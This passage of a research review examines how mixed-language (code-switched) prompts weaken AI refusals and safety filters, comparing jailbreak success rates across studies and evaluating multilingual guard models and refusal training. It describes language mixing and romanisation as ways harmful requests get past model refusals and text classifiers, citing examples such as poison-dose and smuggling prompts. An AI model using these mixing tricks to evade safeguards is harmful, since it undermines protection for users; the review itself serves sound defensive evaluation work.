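Mistral gave harmful answers to 64% of fully mixed Bengali questions. The rate was 28% when only the most toxic word was in Bengali and 18% when the two most toxic words were. Translating moderately toxic words had much more effect, with an average rate across languages of about 64%, compared with 72% for fully mixed questions. Banerjee and colleagues infer that the context around the toxic words matters more than the words themselves.

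Two other explanations are possible. Translating the most toxic word may have removed the harm from the question. In one example, "psychopaths" became a Bengali word for mad people, and the model wrote about people who pretend to be mad. The prompts also asked for mixed-language answers, which may itself weaken refusals. This would help explain why questions almost entirely in English still got so many harmful answers.

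Adding a translation step, such as translating only the high-risk words, recovered about 80% of the lost safety. On average, a recovery of that size would lower the attack success rate from 69% to about 21%. This suggests that the models already had much of the necessary refusal behaviour but did not apply it to mixed-language text. Code-switching augmentation is meant to fix this failure without a separate translation step.

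### Newer models and partly translated prompts

Some newer models refuse mixed-language requests almost as reliably as English ones. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) divided each of 190 harmful requests into the wording that asks for something, such as "Write a script", and the harmful content. They put each part in English, Chinese or Spanish and left any remaining words in English. GPT-5.4-mini refused at least 97% of the requests in each of the nine combinations, while Mistral Small 4 refused between 74% and 88%.

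Translating the harmful content tended to reduce refusals more than translating the opening words did. The difference was 13.7 percentage points for Mistral in Spanish (95% interval 8.4 to 18.9). For Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek it was about 5 points in three of four comparisons, none significant after correction for multiple tests. The harmful content was longer, averaging 14 characters in Chinese against about 6 for the opening words, so the models may have responded to the amount of foreign text. This could also reconcile the result with Banerjee and colleagues' finding about toxic words, because Zhou and colleagues translated a whole phrase, including the context around the toxic word.

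Chinese and Spanish are among the best-supported languages, and the prompts kept an English frame. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, tested three older, smaller models in 18 languages. They paired each harmful English prompt with a harmless version and translated only the words that differed. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that Llama-3.1-8B did not refuse.

| Language | Harmful phrase translated | Whole prompt translated |
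|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 82% | 100% |
| Zulu | 85% | 97% |

Llama was slightly safer when part of the prompt stayed in English than when the whole prompt was translated. Aya-Expanse-8B seems to have been less safe on mixed prompts. It failed to refuse 62% of them in both Yoruba and Zulu, compared with about 35% of fully translated prompts on average across the lowest-resource languages. Mixed prompts are therefore not always less risky than fully translated ones, and a developer needs to test both.

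### Prompts written by people

In most of these tests, a program generated the mixed-language prompts. For *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) instead collected about 20,500 different prompts from students in Ghana, Nigeria and two regions of India. The students tried to make image generators produce harmful pictures and could write in whatever languages they preferred. One prompt uses the Hausa word "dabbobi" ("animals") in an English sentence.

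Rastogi and colleagues ran the mixed prompts through two text safety filters, ShieldGemma and Perspective API. They then translated the non-English parts into English with Google Translate and ran the filters again.

| Filter's verdict | ShieldGemma | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in both versions | 92.97% | 74.10% |
| Safe when mixed, unsafe in English | 2.13% | 5.27% |
| Unsafe when mixed, safe in English | 1.57% | 4.97% |
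| Unsafe in both versions | 3.33% | 15.66% |

For 2.13% of the prompts, ShieldGemma flagged the English version but missed the mixed-language version. This percentage is small because ShieldGemma flagged few prompts in either form. The misses make up 39% of the prompts it flagged in English, compared with 25% for Perspective API.

Mixing languages mostly changed which prompts the filters flagged and had little effect on how many. ShieldGemma flagged 5.46% of the prompts in English and 4.90% when mixed, while Perspective API flagged 20.93% and 20.63%. Rastogi and colleagues conclude that mixed prompts can get past the filters, which is true of individual prompts, but nearly as many prompts were flagged only when mixed.

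The comparison also doesn't show which verdict was right. One filter flagged a request for a picture of a man holding "igiya" but accepted it when "rope" replaced that word, so the first verdict was probably a false alarm. The workshops had encouraged students to write prompts that sound harmless but produce offensive images, and a filter that checks only the text is unlikely to catch these. Some filters are now trained on mixed-language text, which could make their verdicts more consistent.

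### Why the figures are not comparable

It would be wrong to conclude from these studies that natural mixing causes a 2% problem and synthetic mixing a 60-point one. They tested different systems and counted different things:

| Study | Mixed text | System | What the main figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues | Loaded questions, many with a non-English frame | Open chat models | Answers that GPT-4o labelled harmful |
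| Ifebi and colleagues | English prompts with the harmful phrase translated | Three small chat models | Answers that a guard model did not class as refusals |
| Zhou and colleagues | English prompts with phrases in Chinese or Spanish | Four chat models | Refusals, with unsafe help counted separately |
| Rastogi and colleagues | Prompts written by students | Two text filters | Changed verdicts, as a share of all the prompts compared |

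The matrix language may matter a great deal for augmentation. The question about immigrants puts English nouns in a mostly Bengali sentence. Dictionary replacement in English safety data produces the reverse, English sentences with a few foreign words. A model could learn to refuse those training prompts and still fail on the mixing that people in Bengal use.

The choice of test requests also affects the results. Zhou and colleagues began with 300 harmful requests and kept the 190 that passed their checks in all nine combinations. None of the 45 copyright requests passed, and only three of the 20 about chemical or biological harm did. The refusal rates therefore provide little evidence about how models handle either kind of request.

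### Refused, complied or confused

A model can also respond to a harmful prompt without refusing or helping. Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, an account of a volunteer project from 2026, describes this problem in Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model. The volunteers generated harmful prompts from recent news, mixed English with Hindi or Romanian, and had native or near-native speakers check the results. The model sometimes answered in the wrong language, translated the prompt instead of responding to it, or wrote something incoherent. The volunteers labelled these answers "confused". This category is broader than language confusion, because a model can misunderstand a request and still answer in the expected language.

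About 30% of the answers were confused. The model truly refused 66% of the prompts, but a two-way score that asks only whether an answer is harmful would have rated it 96% safe. If $r$, $c$ and $u$ are the shares of refused, confused and complied answers, the two-way score is

$$r + c = 1 - u.$$

Ifebi and colleagues effectively used the opposite rule. After removing incoherent answers, they counted every answer that was not a refusal as a successful attack, so their measure of safety is close to $r$ alone. They found almost no incoherent answers, but their filter checked only the language, length and characters of each answer. An answer that only translated a harmful prompt into fluent English would pass this filter and probably count as a successful attack.

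Suppose a developer trains Tiny Aya on mixed-language text, and it then understands every prompt. The first row below gives its approximate results for 100 harmful prompts before the training, and the other three rows give hypothetical results after it.

| | Refused | Confused | Complied | Two-way safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66 | 30 | 4 | 96% |
| The model refuses the 30 at the same rate as the rest | 94 | 0 | 6 | 94% |
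| The model refuses half of the 30 | 81 | 0 | 19 | 81% |
| The model refuses all 30 and three it used to answer | 99 | 0 | 1 | 99% |

In the second row, the model refused 66 (94%) of the 70 prompts that did not confuse it, and treated the other 30 in the same way. The two-way score falls by two points, while the number of true refusals rises by 28. In the third row, a score based on refusals improves by 15 points, although the two-way score drops by 15, which alone would suggest a serious loss of safety.

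Neither score is enough on its own. The fall in the two-way score reflects a real increase in harmful answers, from 4 to 19. But the model's earlier safety depended on its failure to understand prompts, which also made it less useful for harmless requests and could disappear with any improvement in its language skills. To show what augmentation did, developers should report all three shares before and after training, along with over-refusal on harmless mixed prompts.

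Confused answers can also hide damage to a model's safety. When the volunteers fine-tuned Tiny Aya on harmful English examples, about 44% to 45% of its answers to the test prompts were confused. Those answers would all count as safe under a two-way score.

*Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar effect, "robustness-by-failure", in models that process images. When harmful text inside an image was not in English, the models rarely refused it but still gave fewer unsafe answers, apparently because they had failed to read it.

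Confusion may also help explain contradictory results for text in unfamiliar scripts. In Ifebi and colleagues' tests, Llama failed to refuse 15% of harmful prompts in ordinary Hindi but 99% when a program converted the Hindi to Latin letters. Llama may have misunderstood the prompt in some of those cases. In *IndicJR*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri instead found that attacks succeeded less often with Latin-letter or mixed prompts when the model had to answer in a fixed data format. In their free-form tests, attacks almost always succeeded, so the script could make little difference.

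Evidence is mixed on whether models would refuse more often if they understood prompts better. Ifebi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' internal vectors and found that the classifiers could usually distinguish harmful from harmless prompts, except in some of the lowest-resource languages. The models still complied with many of the prompts that the classifiers identified as harmful, though these measurements used fully translated prompts rather than mixed-language ones.

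To test whether Gemini understood the prompts, Zhou and colleagues asked it to state what each one requested. It recovered both parts of the request for 70% of the prompts. Among the requests it understood in both versions being compared, translating the harmful content still reduced refusals more than translating the opening words did, by 4.6 points in Spanish and 6.0 in Chinese. Misunderstanding therefore does not explain the whole difference, though the Spanish result was no longer statistically significant.

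*Competence Collapse in Code-Mixed Generation* (Yadav, 2026) reports that models gave less useful answers to mixed Hindi-English prompts. Adding a vector to the models' internal computations during generation made the answers more useful and also strengthened safety behaviour across six open models. The method required only 50 calibration examples and left the models' weights unchanged.

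## Safety classifiers trained on mixed text

Many chatbots rely on a guard model to screen each prompt before they answer it. Mixed training data are easier to make for a guard model than for a chatbot, because each example needs only a label, not a written answer. In *BanglaShield*, Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026) made such data for Bangla, which has roughly 250 million speakers. Theirs is the clearest test of the method so far, because they trained the same classifier separately on mixed and unmixed versions of the same prompts.

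### Bangla in three written forms

Kabir and colleagues gathered 10,245 Bangla prompts from six sources and labeled each one "Safe", "Offensive", "Harmful" or "Severe". "Safe" prompts ask for nothing harmful, and "Offensive" prompts contain insults but don't ask for harmful help. "Harmful" prompts ask for help with lower-risk harms, and "Severe" prompts ask for help with higher-risk ones.

Every prompt appears in three forms: the original Bangla script, a romanised version and a mixed version. A language model produced the romanised version by rewriting the same words in Latin letters, as many Bangla speakers do online. A program produced the mixed version by combining Bangla with English for 60% of the prompts, Hindi for 25% and Urdu for 15%. It translated the whole prompt into the second language, linked the words of the two versions with a word aligner, and replaced between 35% and 50%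 of the linked Bangla words with their counterparts. Some words had no counterpart, so the program replaced 40% of all the words on average.

The remaining words kept their Bangla script and word order, which makes Bangla the matrix language. Most augmentation instead puts foreign words into English sentences. The labelled prompts were originally in Bangla, so the experiment tests transfer between forms of Bangla, not from English to Bangla.

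Kabir and colleagues used MuRIL, an encoder for Indian languages with 237 million parameters, as the classifier. They fine-tuned one version on each of the three forms of 7,172 prompts, and a fourth on all three forms together. They then tested each version on all three forms of 2,049 other prompts. They kept all forms of a prompt in either the training set or the test set, so no version was trained on another form of a test prompt.

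They scored the classifiers by macro-F1, which is the plain average of the F1 scores for the four labels:

$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{4}\left(F1_{\text{Safe}} + F1_{\text{Offensive}} + F1_{\text{Harmful}} + F1_{\text{Severe}}\right).$$

Each label therefore counts equally, however many prompts carry it. A classifier that called every test prompt Safe would score about 13.

| Training text | Training prompts | Tested on Bangla script | Tested on mixes | Tested on romanised text |
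|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla script | 7,172 | 87.2 | 76.3 | 39.4 |
| Mixes | 7,172 | 81.2 | 85.9 | 42.9 |
| Romanised text | 7,172 | 44.7 | 34.6 | 80.2 |
| All three | 21,516 | 87.8 | 88.3 | 84.4 |

### Transfer within a script and across scripts

The classifier trained only on mixes scored 81.2 on plain Bangla, 4.7 points lower than on mixes, so most of what it learned carried over to monolingual text in the matrix language. The classifier trained on plain Bangla lost 10.9 points when tested on mixes. This difference makes sense because a mixed prompt keeps about 60% of its Bangla words, while the classifier trained on plain Bangla was not trained on any labelled prompts containing English, Hindi or Urdu words.

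Although mixed training carried over to plain Bangla, it scored six points lower there than plain training did. A developer who makes mixes this way already has the plain prompts, so the practical question is whether to add the mixes to them. The closest evidence is in the last row of the table, where training on all three forms scored 0.6 points higher on plain Bangla than training on plain Bangla alone. That difference is too small to mean much after a single training run.

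Neither plain nor mixed training prepared the classifier for Latin letters. It scored 39.4 and 42.9 on the romanised prompts, even though they contain the same words in the same order as the originals. MuRIL's pretraining had included pairs of texts in native and Latin script, so the encoder must have had some link between "বিক্রেতার" and "bikretar" ("the seller's"), but fine-tuning in one script did not make enough use of it. Mazumder and colleagues found the same dependence on script when they measured where encoders place Hindi-English sentences.

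When tested on romanised text, mixed training did slightly better than plain training, possibly because the English words in the mixes were in Latin letters. These words gave little help in the other direction, as the classifier trained on romanised Bangla scored only 34.6 on mixes, its worst result.

Training on all three forms brought every score to 84 or above. Kabir and colleagues conclude that a developer needs romanised text together with either plain or mixed Bangla. This is plausible, but they didn't train on any pair of forms, so the table can't show whether the mixed text helped beyond the other two forms. The pooled classifier was also trained on three times as many prompts as the others, though these were three versions of the same 7,172 requests. Training on three copies of the plain prompts would have shown how much of the gain came from the longer training.

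General-purpose chat models had similar trouble with script. Kabir and colleagues asked six of them to assign the same labels without training them for the task. None was a leading model of late 2026. Their average macro-F1 was 38.4 on Bangla script, 36.1 on mixed text and 30.7 on romanised text. GPT-4.1 mini refused to say how much poison would kill a fox when the question was in Bangla script or mixed text, but gave a quantity when it was in Latin letters.

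### Faulty mixes and predictable labels

The same program generated the mixed text for both training and testing, and nobody checked it by hand. The score of 85.9 therefore comes from the easiest kind of test, where a classifier can benefit from having learned the program's patterns. Kabir and colleagues say that replacing words preserves a prompt's meaning and label, but their printed examples include two clear errors.

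One harmless prompt asks how to request help from a seller. The program replaced the Bangla word for "help" with the English word "for", apparently because the aligner had linked it to the wrong part of "ask for help". The other error is in a prompt labelled Harmful, which asks how to discourage cancer patients from having treatment. In the mixed version, the Hindi word for "treatment" replaces the Bangla word for "discourage", which removes the harmful part of the request but leaves the label unchanged. A classifier trained on such prompts could learn to treat questions about cancer treatment as harmful, and it would score better for doing so on test prompts with the same fault.

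Two examples cannot show how common these errors are. A Bangla speaker who also reads English and Hindi could estimate the rate from a few hundred prompts.

Much of the classifier's lead of more than 40 points over the best chat model probably comes from how the prompts were labeled. Kabir and colleagues assigned labels by rule from the categories in the original data sets and did not review individual prompts. For example, every prompt from the "Mental Health" category of one source counts as Harmful. The classifier could learn these rules during training, but the chat models were given only the names of the four labels.

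Most of the Safe prompts were also easy to recognise. Of the 698 in the test set, 576 came from negative product reviews that a program had put into fixed templates for customer-support requests. The pooled classifier labelled all 576 correctly in every form. It mislabelled at most 1% of unsafe prompts as Safe, but the test included only 122 other Safe prompts, so it provides little evidence about over-refusal in ordinary use.

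LinguaSafe, one of the six sources, is a harder test because it contains a fair number of examples with each of the four labels. On this source, the pooled classifier was 78.3% accurate on Bangla script, 79.5% on mixed text and 72.8% on romanised text. These figures are lower than the overall ones, but the pattern across the three forms is the same.

The mixes also differ from much real writing because they keep the Bangla words in Bangla script. People who write Bangla in Latin letters often add English words too, but none of the three forms combines Latin-script Bangla with English. *Indi-RomCoM* (2026) tests models on several Indian languages written in Latin letters and mixed with English, and most of the general models scored below 50% at detecting harm.

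Results from one generator may not hold for another. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026), which compares English hate speech with synthetic Tamil-English versions, states that its findings apply only to the program that generated those versions. Changing the data set can also make classifiers less precise, even within one language pair. In *Conditional Reliability of Toxicity Signals for Multilingual and Code-Mixed Abuse Detection* (2026), ordinary classifiers for Indian code-mixed text selected the 10% of posts they scored as most likely to be abusive. Across all the experiments, 93.0% of those posts were abusive, but the figure was 84.6% when the classifiers moved from one Hinglish data set to another.

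### A test set with ten languages

Kabir and colleagues did not compare mixed training with training on complete translations. The best evidence about training on translations comes from guard models that developers trained on several languages separately and then tested on mixed prompts. Several of these developers used CSRT, a test set from *Code-Switching Red-Teaming* (Yoo, Yang and Lee, 2024).

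CSRT starts from MultiJail, a collection of 315 harmful English prompts that people translated into nine other languages. GPT-4o merged all ten versions of each prompt into one. The merged prompts average 7.8 languages each, and about a fifth of the text is English. Few people write this way, so CSRT tests how a guard model performs on extreme synthetic mixing.

It also contains no harmless prompts. If every prompt counts as unsafe, a guard model cannot raise a false alarm, and its F1 depends only on recall $R$, the share of prompts it flags:

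$$F1 = \frac{2R}{1+R}.$$

A program that flagged everything would have an F1 of 100%. F1 also understates misses, since a guard model that misses 20% of the prompts still scores 89%.

### PolyGuard and CREST

*PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned three language models on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. About 1.47 million were English examples or their machine translations, and the other 0.43 million came from real conversations between users and chatbots. These conversations may contain some natural code-switching, so PolyGuard doesn't test the effect of training on translated text alone.

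Kumar and colleagues tested the models on CSRT and on Aegis, another safety data set. Their results for the unmixed versions of the same prompts are useful for comparison. A program relabelled the CSRT and MultiJail prompts for this test, so some may count as safe.

| F1 | MultiJail, English | MultiJail, translated | CSRT mixes | Aegis, English | Aegis, translated | Aegis, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
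| PolyGuard, Qwen (7B) | 94.1 | 86.4 | 88.6 | 87.9 | 83.0 | 85.1 |
| PolyGuard, Ministral (8B) | 95.2 | 83.1 | 90.0 | 87.0 | 81.2 | 83.8 |
| PolyGuard, Smol (0.5B) | 94.4 | 73.6 | 84.1 | 84.7 | 72.9 | 80.3 |

In all six comparisons, the mixed prompts were harder than English but easier than complete translations. The gap between mixed prompts and translations was largest for the smallest model, which had an F1 of 84.1 on CSRT and 73.6 on the translations. MultiJail includes Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, which are not among PolyGuard's 17 languages. A prompt entirely in Javanese may be unreadable to the model, while a CSRT prompt nearly always contains English and other languages it was trained on. Languages missing from the training data were a bigger problem for these guard models than mixing was.

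The real conversations probably don't explain this result. Adding them to the translated data changed the Qwen model's average on three other groups of tests by −1.2 to +1.5 points, but Kumar and colleagues don't report this average for mixed prompts.

*CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) is a cleaner test because each of its training texts is entirely in one language. Bansal and Mishra translated about 30,000 labelled English examples into 12 other languages and fine-tuned XLM-R on all 13. To choose the languages, they translated MultiJail into 100 languages, averaged XLM-R's vectors for each language, and grouped the averages into eight clusters. They then picked one or two well-supported languages from each cluster.

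They report the following F1 scores on CSRT. The last column applies the formula above and assumes that they counted every prompt as unsafe.

| Guard model | F1 on CSRT | Prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| CREST-Base | 93.2 | 13% |
| CREST-Large | 92.5 | 14% |
| PolyGuard, Qwen | 90.6 | 17% |
| PolyGuard, Smol | 85.4 | 25% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 76.9 | 38% |
| DuoGuard | 53.1 | 64% |

CREST did best, although its training data contained no mixed text and had labelled examples in only five of CSRT's ten languages. On the unmixed MultiJail prompts, across all their languages, the Base version scored 93.4 and the Large version 93.3. Mixing ten languages therefore lowered CREST's scores by less than a point.

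There are two reasons to be cautious about CREST's first place on CSRT. CSRT's prompts come from MultiJail, which Bansal and Mishra had already used to choose CREST's training languages. They used only the text, not the labels, so CREST's advantage from this is probably small. The larger concern is false alarms. On XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous, CREST's F1 was only 67 to 70. A guard model that flags too many prompts would do well on CSRT for that reason alone.

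DuoGuard's low score suggests that the languages in the training data matter a great deal. DuoGuard and the smallest PolyGuard model both started from half-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and trained on more than 1.7 million examples. About 94% of DuoGuard's examples were in English, while PolyGuard's covered 17 languages, and DuoGuard scored 32 points lower on CSRT. The training methods also differed, so language coverage may not account for the whole gap.

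### Mixes of two languages

Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025), in *MrGuard*, used mixed text closer to ordinary bilingual writing. Each example combines English with one other language, as in "How to 绕过 the bank's 信用审查?" (how to bypass the bank's credit check). They used these examples only for testing.

MrGuard was trained on about 30,000 English examples and 6,000 in Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Spanish. It writes a short explanation before each verdict. In a second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded correct verdicts on prompts that GPT-4o-mini had adapted to each language with slang and local references. The table shows F1 on MultiJail, with every prompt counted as unsafe.

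| Guard model | Training examples | English | Two-language mixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MrGuard | five languages, with explanations | 98.2 | 96.7 |
| GuardReasoner | English, with explanations | 95.4 | 93.0 |
| WildGuard | English | 95.2 | 81.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | not disclosed | 80.7 | 77.1 |
| DuoGuard | mostly English | 90.6 | 71.2 |
| Aegis 2.0 | English | 86.7 | 45.6 |

MrGuard's F1 fell by only 1.5 points, though by the formula above its misses rose from about 3.5% to 6.4% of the prompts. GuardReasoner, which was trained only on English, lost 2.4 points, so a guard model may not need mixed or translated examples to handle this kind of text.

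English training did not always carry over so well. Aegis 2.0 lost 41 points, although it started from the same Llama model and English examples as MrGuard. MrGuard's explanations, its examples in other languages and its reinforcement learning could each account for some of the difference. GuardReasoner also writes explanations, which suggests that these help. A guard model that describes the request before judging it may make better use of what the underlying language model has already learned. A second test, with prompts from another data set, gave a similar result, with GuardReasoner losing 1.6 points and Aegis 2.0 losing 26.9.

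Yang and colleagues did not report how each training step affected scores on mixed-language prompts, so the cause of those scores remains uncertain. Their test included no harmless mixed-language prompts, so it could not show whether MrGuard wrongly flags them.

Kabir and colleagues list X-Guard among the guard models for code-switched input, but Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) did not train it on mixed text. The system identifies a prompt's language, translates the prompt into English, and passes the translation to a safety classifier. Upadhayay and Behzadan trained the translator on complete texts from 132 languages and the classifier on English.

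X-Guard's "code-switching" test has 100 prompts, each of which places one question between two safe questions in other languages. No sentence mixes languages. X-Guard recognises this format and translates the questions one by one. It was 83% accurate, compared with 62% for Llama Guard 3. Half of the prompts were safe, so always answering "safe" would have scored 50%. The result supports splitting up such prompts before translating them, but it doesn't show how X-Guard would handle an English word in a Nepali sentence.

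### Whether translated training is enough

Classifiers trained on complete translations seem to make binary decisions nearly as well on synthetic mixed prompts as on unmixed ones. CREST lost less than a point on mixed prompts, and PolyGuard did better on them than on translations. The Bangla experiment seems to contradict this, since training on mixed text beat training on unmixed text by 9.6 points on mixed prompts.

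The plain classifier learned only from Bangla, which may be part of the explanation, while CREST and PolyGuard had labelled examples in many languages, including most of the main languages in the mixes. The scoring also differs. A classifier that labels a Severe prompt Harmful loses macro-F1, but a guard model that only has to answer "safe" or "unsafe" would be correct if it answered "unsafe". Kabir and colleagues don't report how many unsafe mixed prompts the plain classifier labelled Safe, which would show whether it missed the harm or only misjudged its severity. A classifier trained on the mixes could also learn the errors of the program that made them, which would help only on mixes from the same program.

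Kabir and colleagues also ran three existing guard models on their prompts, including *IndicGuard* (2026), which covers Indian languages. The table shows the share of unsafe prompts that each model labeled safe.

| Guard model | Bangla script | Mixes | Romanised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% |
| PolyGuard, Qwen | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% |

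Mixing raised the miss rate by only two or three percentage points, which agrees with the results from CREST and PolyGuard. But all three guard models missed at least 30% of the unsafe prompts in ordinary Bangla. Romanisation nearly doubled PolyGuard's miss rate and more than doubled IndicGuard's. Llama Guard 3 missed fewer prompts in Latin letters, but it flagged 19.8% of the harmless ones, up from 1.0% in Bangla script. A developer who wants to protect Bangla speakers would therefore gain more from labelled examples in ordinary and romanised Bangla than from making a multilingual guard model more robust to mixing.

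No study has yet trained one classifier on mixed prompts and another on complete translations of the same prompts, then tested both on mixes from a different source. The Bangla data would make this fairly easy, because the mixing program translated each prompt in full before swapping any words, and so produced the English, Hindi and Urdu versions the comparison needs. The best test would use harmful and harmless prompts written by bilingual people, since programs generated both CSRT and the Bangla mixes.

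## Refusal training with mixed text or with full translation

A guard model only has to label mixed-language prompts, but a chatbot has to refuse the harmful ones and still answer the harmless ones. The direct way to teach this would be to replace some words in harmful English prompts with words from another language and pair each prompt with a refusal. Searches of research preprints found no experiment that did this, and Lemofouet and colleagues' systematic review of 50 studies describes none. There are therefore no results for any of the four test conditions, from synthetic mixes to monolingual non-English text.

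The closest method is the preference training that Oh and colleagues used to teach OLMo which language to answer in. They sampled several answers to each mixed prompt from OLMo and chose both the preferred and the rejected answer from these, so the model could already write either one. A developer could do the same with refusals and compliant answers.

Researchers have instead trained chat models on harmful prompts translated in full into many languages, and tested them on prompts that were each in a single language. The results show how well this training works on prompts written entirely in Latvian or Swahili, but not on prompts that mix languages. Safety classifiers trained on full translations performed well on synthetic mixed-language text, so chat models might too, although a chat model can recognise a harmful request and still comply with it.

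### Preference training in 12 European languages

Krasnodębska and colleagues built their data set, RefusEU, to find out whether English refusal training is enough. They had a language model write harmful questions separately in each language, based on descriptions of crimes and writing styles, instead of translating the prompts. Llama-3.1-70B wrote the refusals, and a version of it that no longer refused wrote the compliant answers. All 1,200 examples checked by hand contained a valid refusal.

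The experiments used two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, whose refusal direction other developers had already removed. Any refusals after training therefore came mostly from the new data. The training method was direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a prompt $x$ with refusal $y_w$ and compliant answer $y_l$, DPO minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

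where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the refusal gains probability relative to the compliant answer.

The table shows the average attack success rate over all 12 languages.

| Training languages | Examples | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
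| None | 0 | 59.4% | 67.9% |
| English | 2,889 | 2.5% | 5.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| All 12 | 34,668 | 3.5% | 0.5% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English training is insufficient, and the larger model's results support this. After English-only training, the model still complied with 19.8% of the harmful prompts in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. Training on all 12 languages lowered these rates to 1.5% and 0.7%.

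For the smaller model, by contrast, English-only training gave a lower average attack success rate than training on all 12 languages, although the paper's text says that the balanced data worked best for both sizes. One reason may be that the smaller model often stopped answering in the user's language after English-only training. The share of answers in the right language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. An English refusal of a Czech prompt still counts as safe, so the attack success rate does not reflect this fault.

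The 12-language set has twelve times as many examples as the English set, so some of the larger model's improvement could come from the extra data. Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the smaller model on one language at a time, with equal amounts of data. Training on English gave an average attack success rate of 2.5%, French 3.5% and Latvian 20.8%. The model trained on Latvian complied with 35% of the English prompts. In seven of the 11 other languages, training on English worked better than training on the language itself. English refusal training can therefore transfer well, at least when an English refusal is acceptable.

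RefusEU contains no harmless prompts. Training hardly changed the models' scores on general exam questions, but those questions don't resemble harmful requests, so the scores are weak evidence of whether the models over-refuse.

### Templates in 44 languages

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, avoid most of a chat model's refusals to translate harmful prompts by removing the harmful words first. Take the prompt "How do I get heroin through airport security?" Their method, MSafeTemp, would process it roughly as follows:

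1. A language model replaces "heroin" with a labelled slot, which leaves the harmless template "How do I get SUBSTANCE through airport security?"
2. The model translates the template and writes two paraphrases of it in the target language.
3. It fills the slot in each of the three templates with up to five harmful terms in that language.
4. It also fills the slot with harmless terms, such as "baby formula", to make closely matched harmless prompts.
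5. For some prompts, it inserts local groups, events or institutions.

Other language models check the templates and the finished prompts. The training data come from 2,000 English prompts and cover 44 languages, including English.

Neuwinger and colleagues first fine-tuned chat models on refusals and helpful answers, mixed with general instructions, then trained them with DPO. They tested the models on prompts made the same way from HarmBench, a different English collection. The table shows results before and after both stages of training. The safety figures are averages over the non-English languages, and the last column gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

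| Model | Attack success rate | Over-refusal | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3% → 51.4% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 80.2% → 72.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0% → 76.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0% → 68.5% |

All four models became safer but worse at mathematics. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the quality of the general instructions they mixed in and the aggressive fine-tuning caused the decline. Over-refusal fell in both Apertus models, rose slightly in Llama and rose sharply in Olmo.

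The first stage alone made over-refusal worse in three of the four models. DPO then reduced it in all four, because about 91% of its 58,272 preference pairs taught the model to answer harmless prompts and only about 5,000 taught it to refuse harmful ones.

Some of the remaining over-refusal may be reasonable. Safety experts who were native or fluent speakers agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels they checked but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, because some prompts labeled harmless still sounded dangerous.

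The improvement was smaller on prompts from other sources, partly because the models already did well on them. On MultiJail, which uses human-translated prompts, Llama's average attack success rate across nine languages fell from 3.3% to 0.9%. On PolygloToxicityPrompts, which tests whether a model continues a text in a toxic way, Llama's score worsened from 4.4% to 6.1%.

### Languages without training examples

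MSafeTemp reduced the attack success rate on HarmBench prompts almost as much in 16 languages that the training data did not cover as in the others.

| Model | 43 trained languages | 16 unseen languages |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% |

Developers may therefore not need safety data in every language, but several of the unseen languages have close relatives in the training data. Bosnian is very similar to Serbian, and Galician to Portuguese. Krasnodębska and colleagues also found that refusals transferred more easily between related languages, such as Polish and Czech. Transfer was much weaker in some African languages. Apertus's rate fell only from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu and from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa.

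Training examples in a language didn't guarantee a lower attack success rate in that language either. Olmo's rate in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1% after training that included Amharic examples. The original model may have misunderstood many of the Amharic prompts, in which case its low rate reflected confusion more than safety.

Neuwinger and colleagues do not compare MSafeTemp with training on the English templates alone, so some of the improvement in both the trained and unseen languages might have come from the English examples.

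### Shared pathways and the value of target-language examples

Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, did make that comparison. They also looked for the parts of a model that carry refusals from English to other languages.

They first scored how much each neuron contributed to refusals in a given language, and kept the neurons that mattered for harmful prompts but not for harmless ones. They then linked two neurons in neighbouring layers if both tended to be active together on harmful prompts, or if changing the first altered the second. The linked neurons form a "safety pathway" for each language. The part of a language's pathway that also belongs to the English one is the shared pathway.

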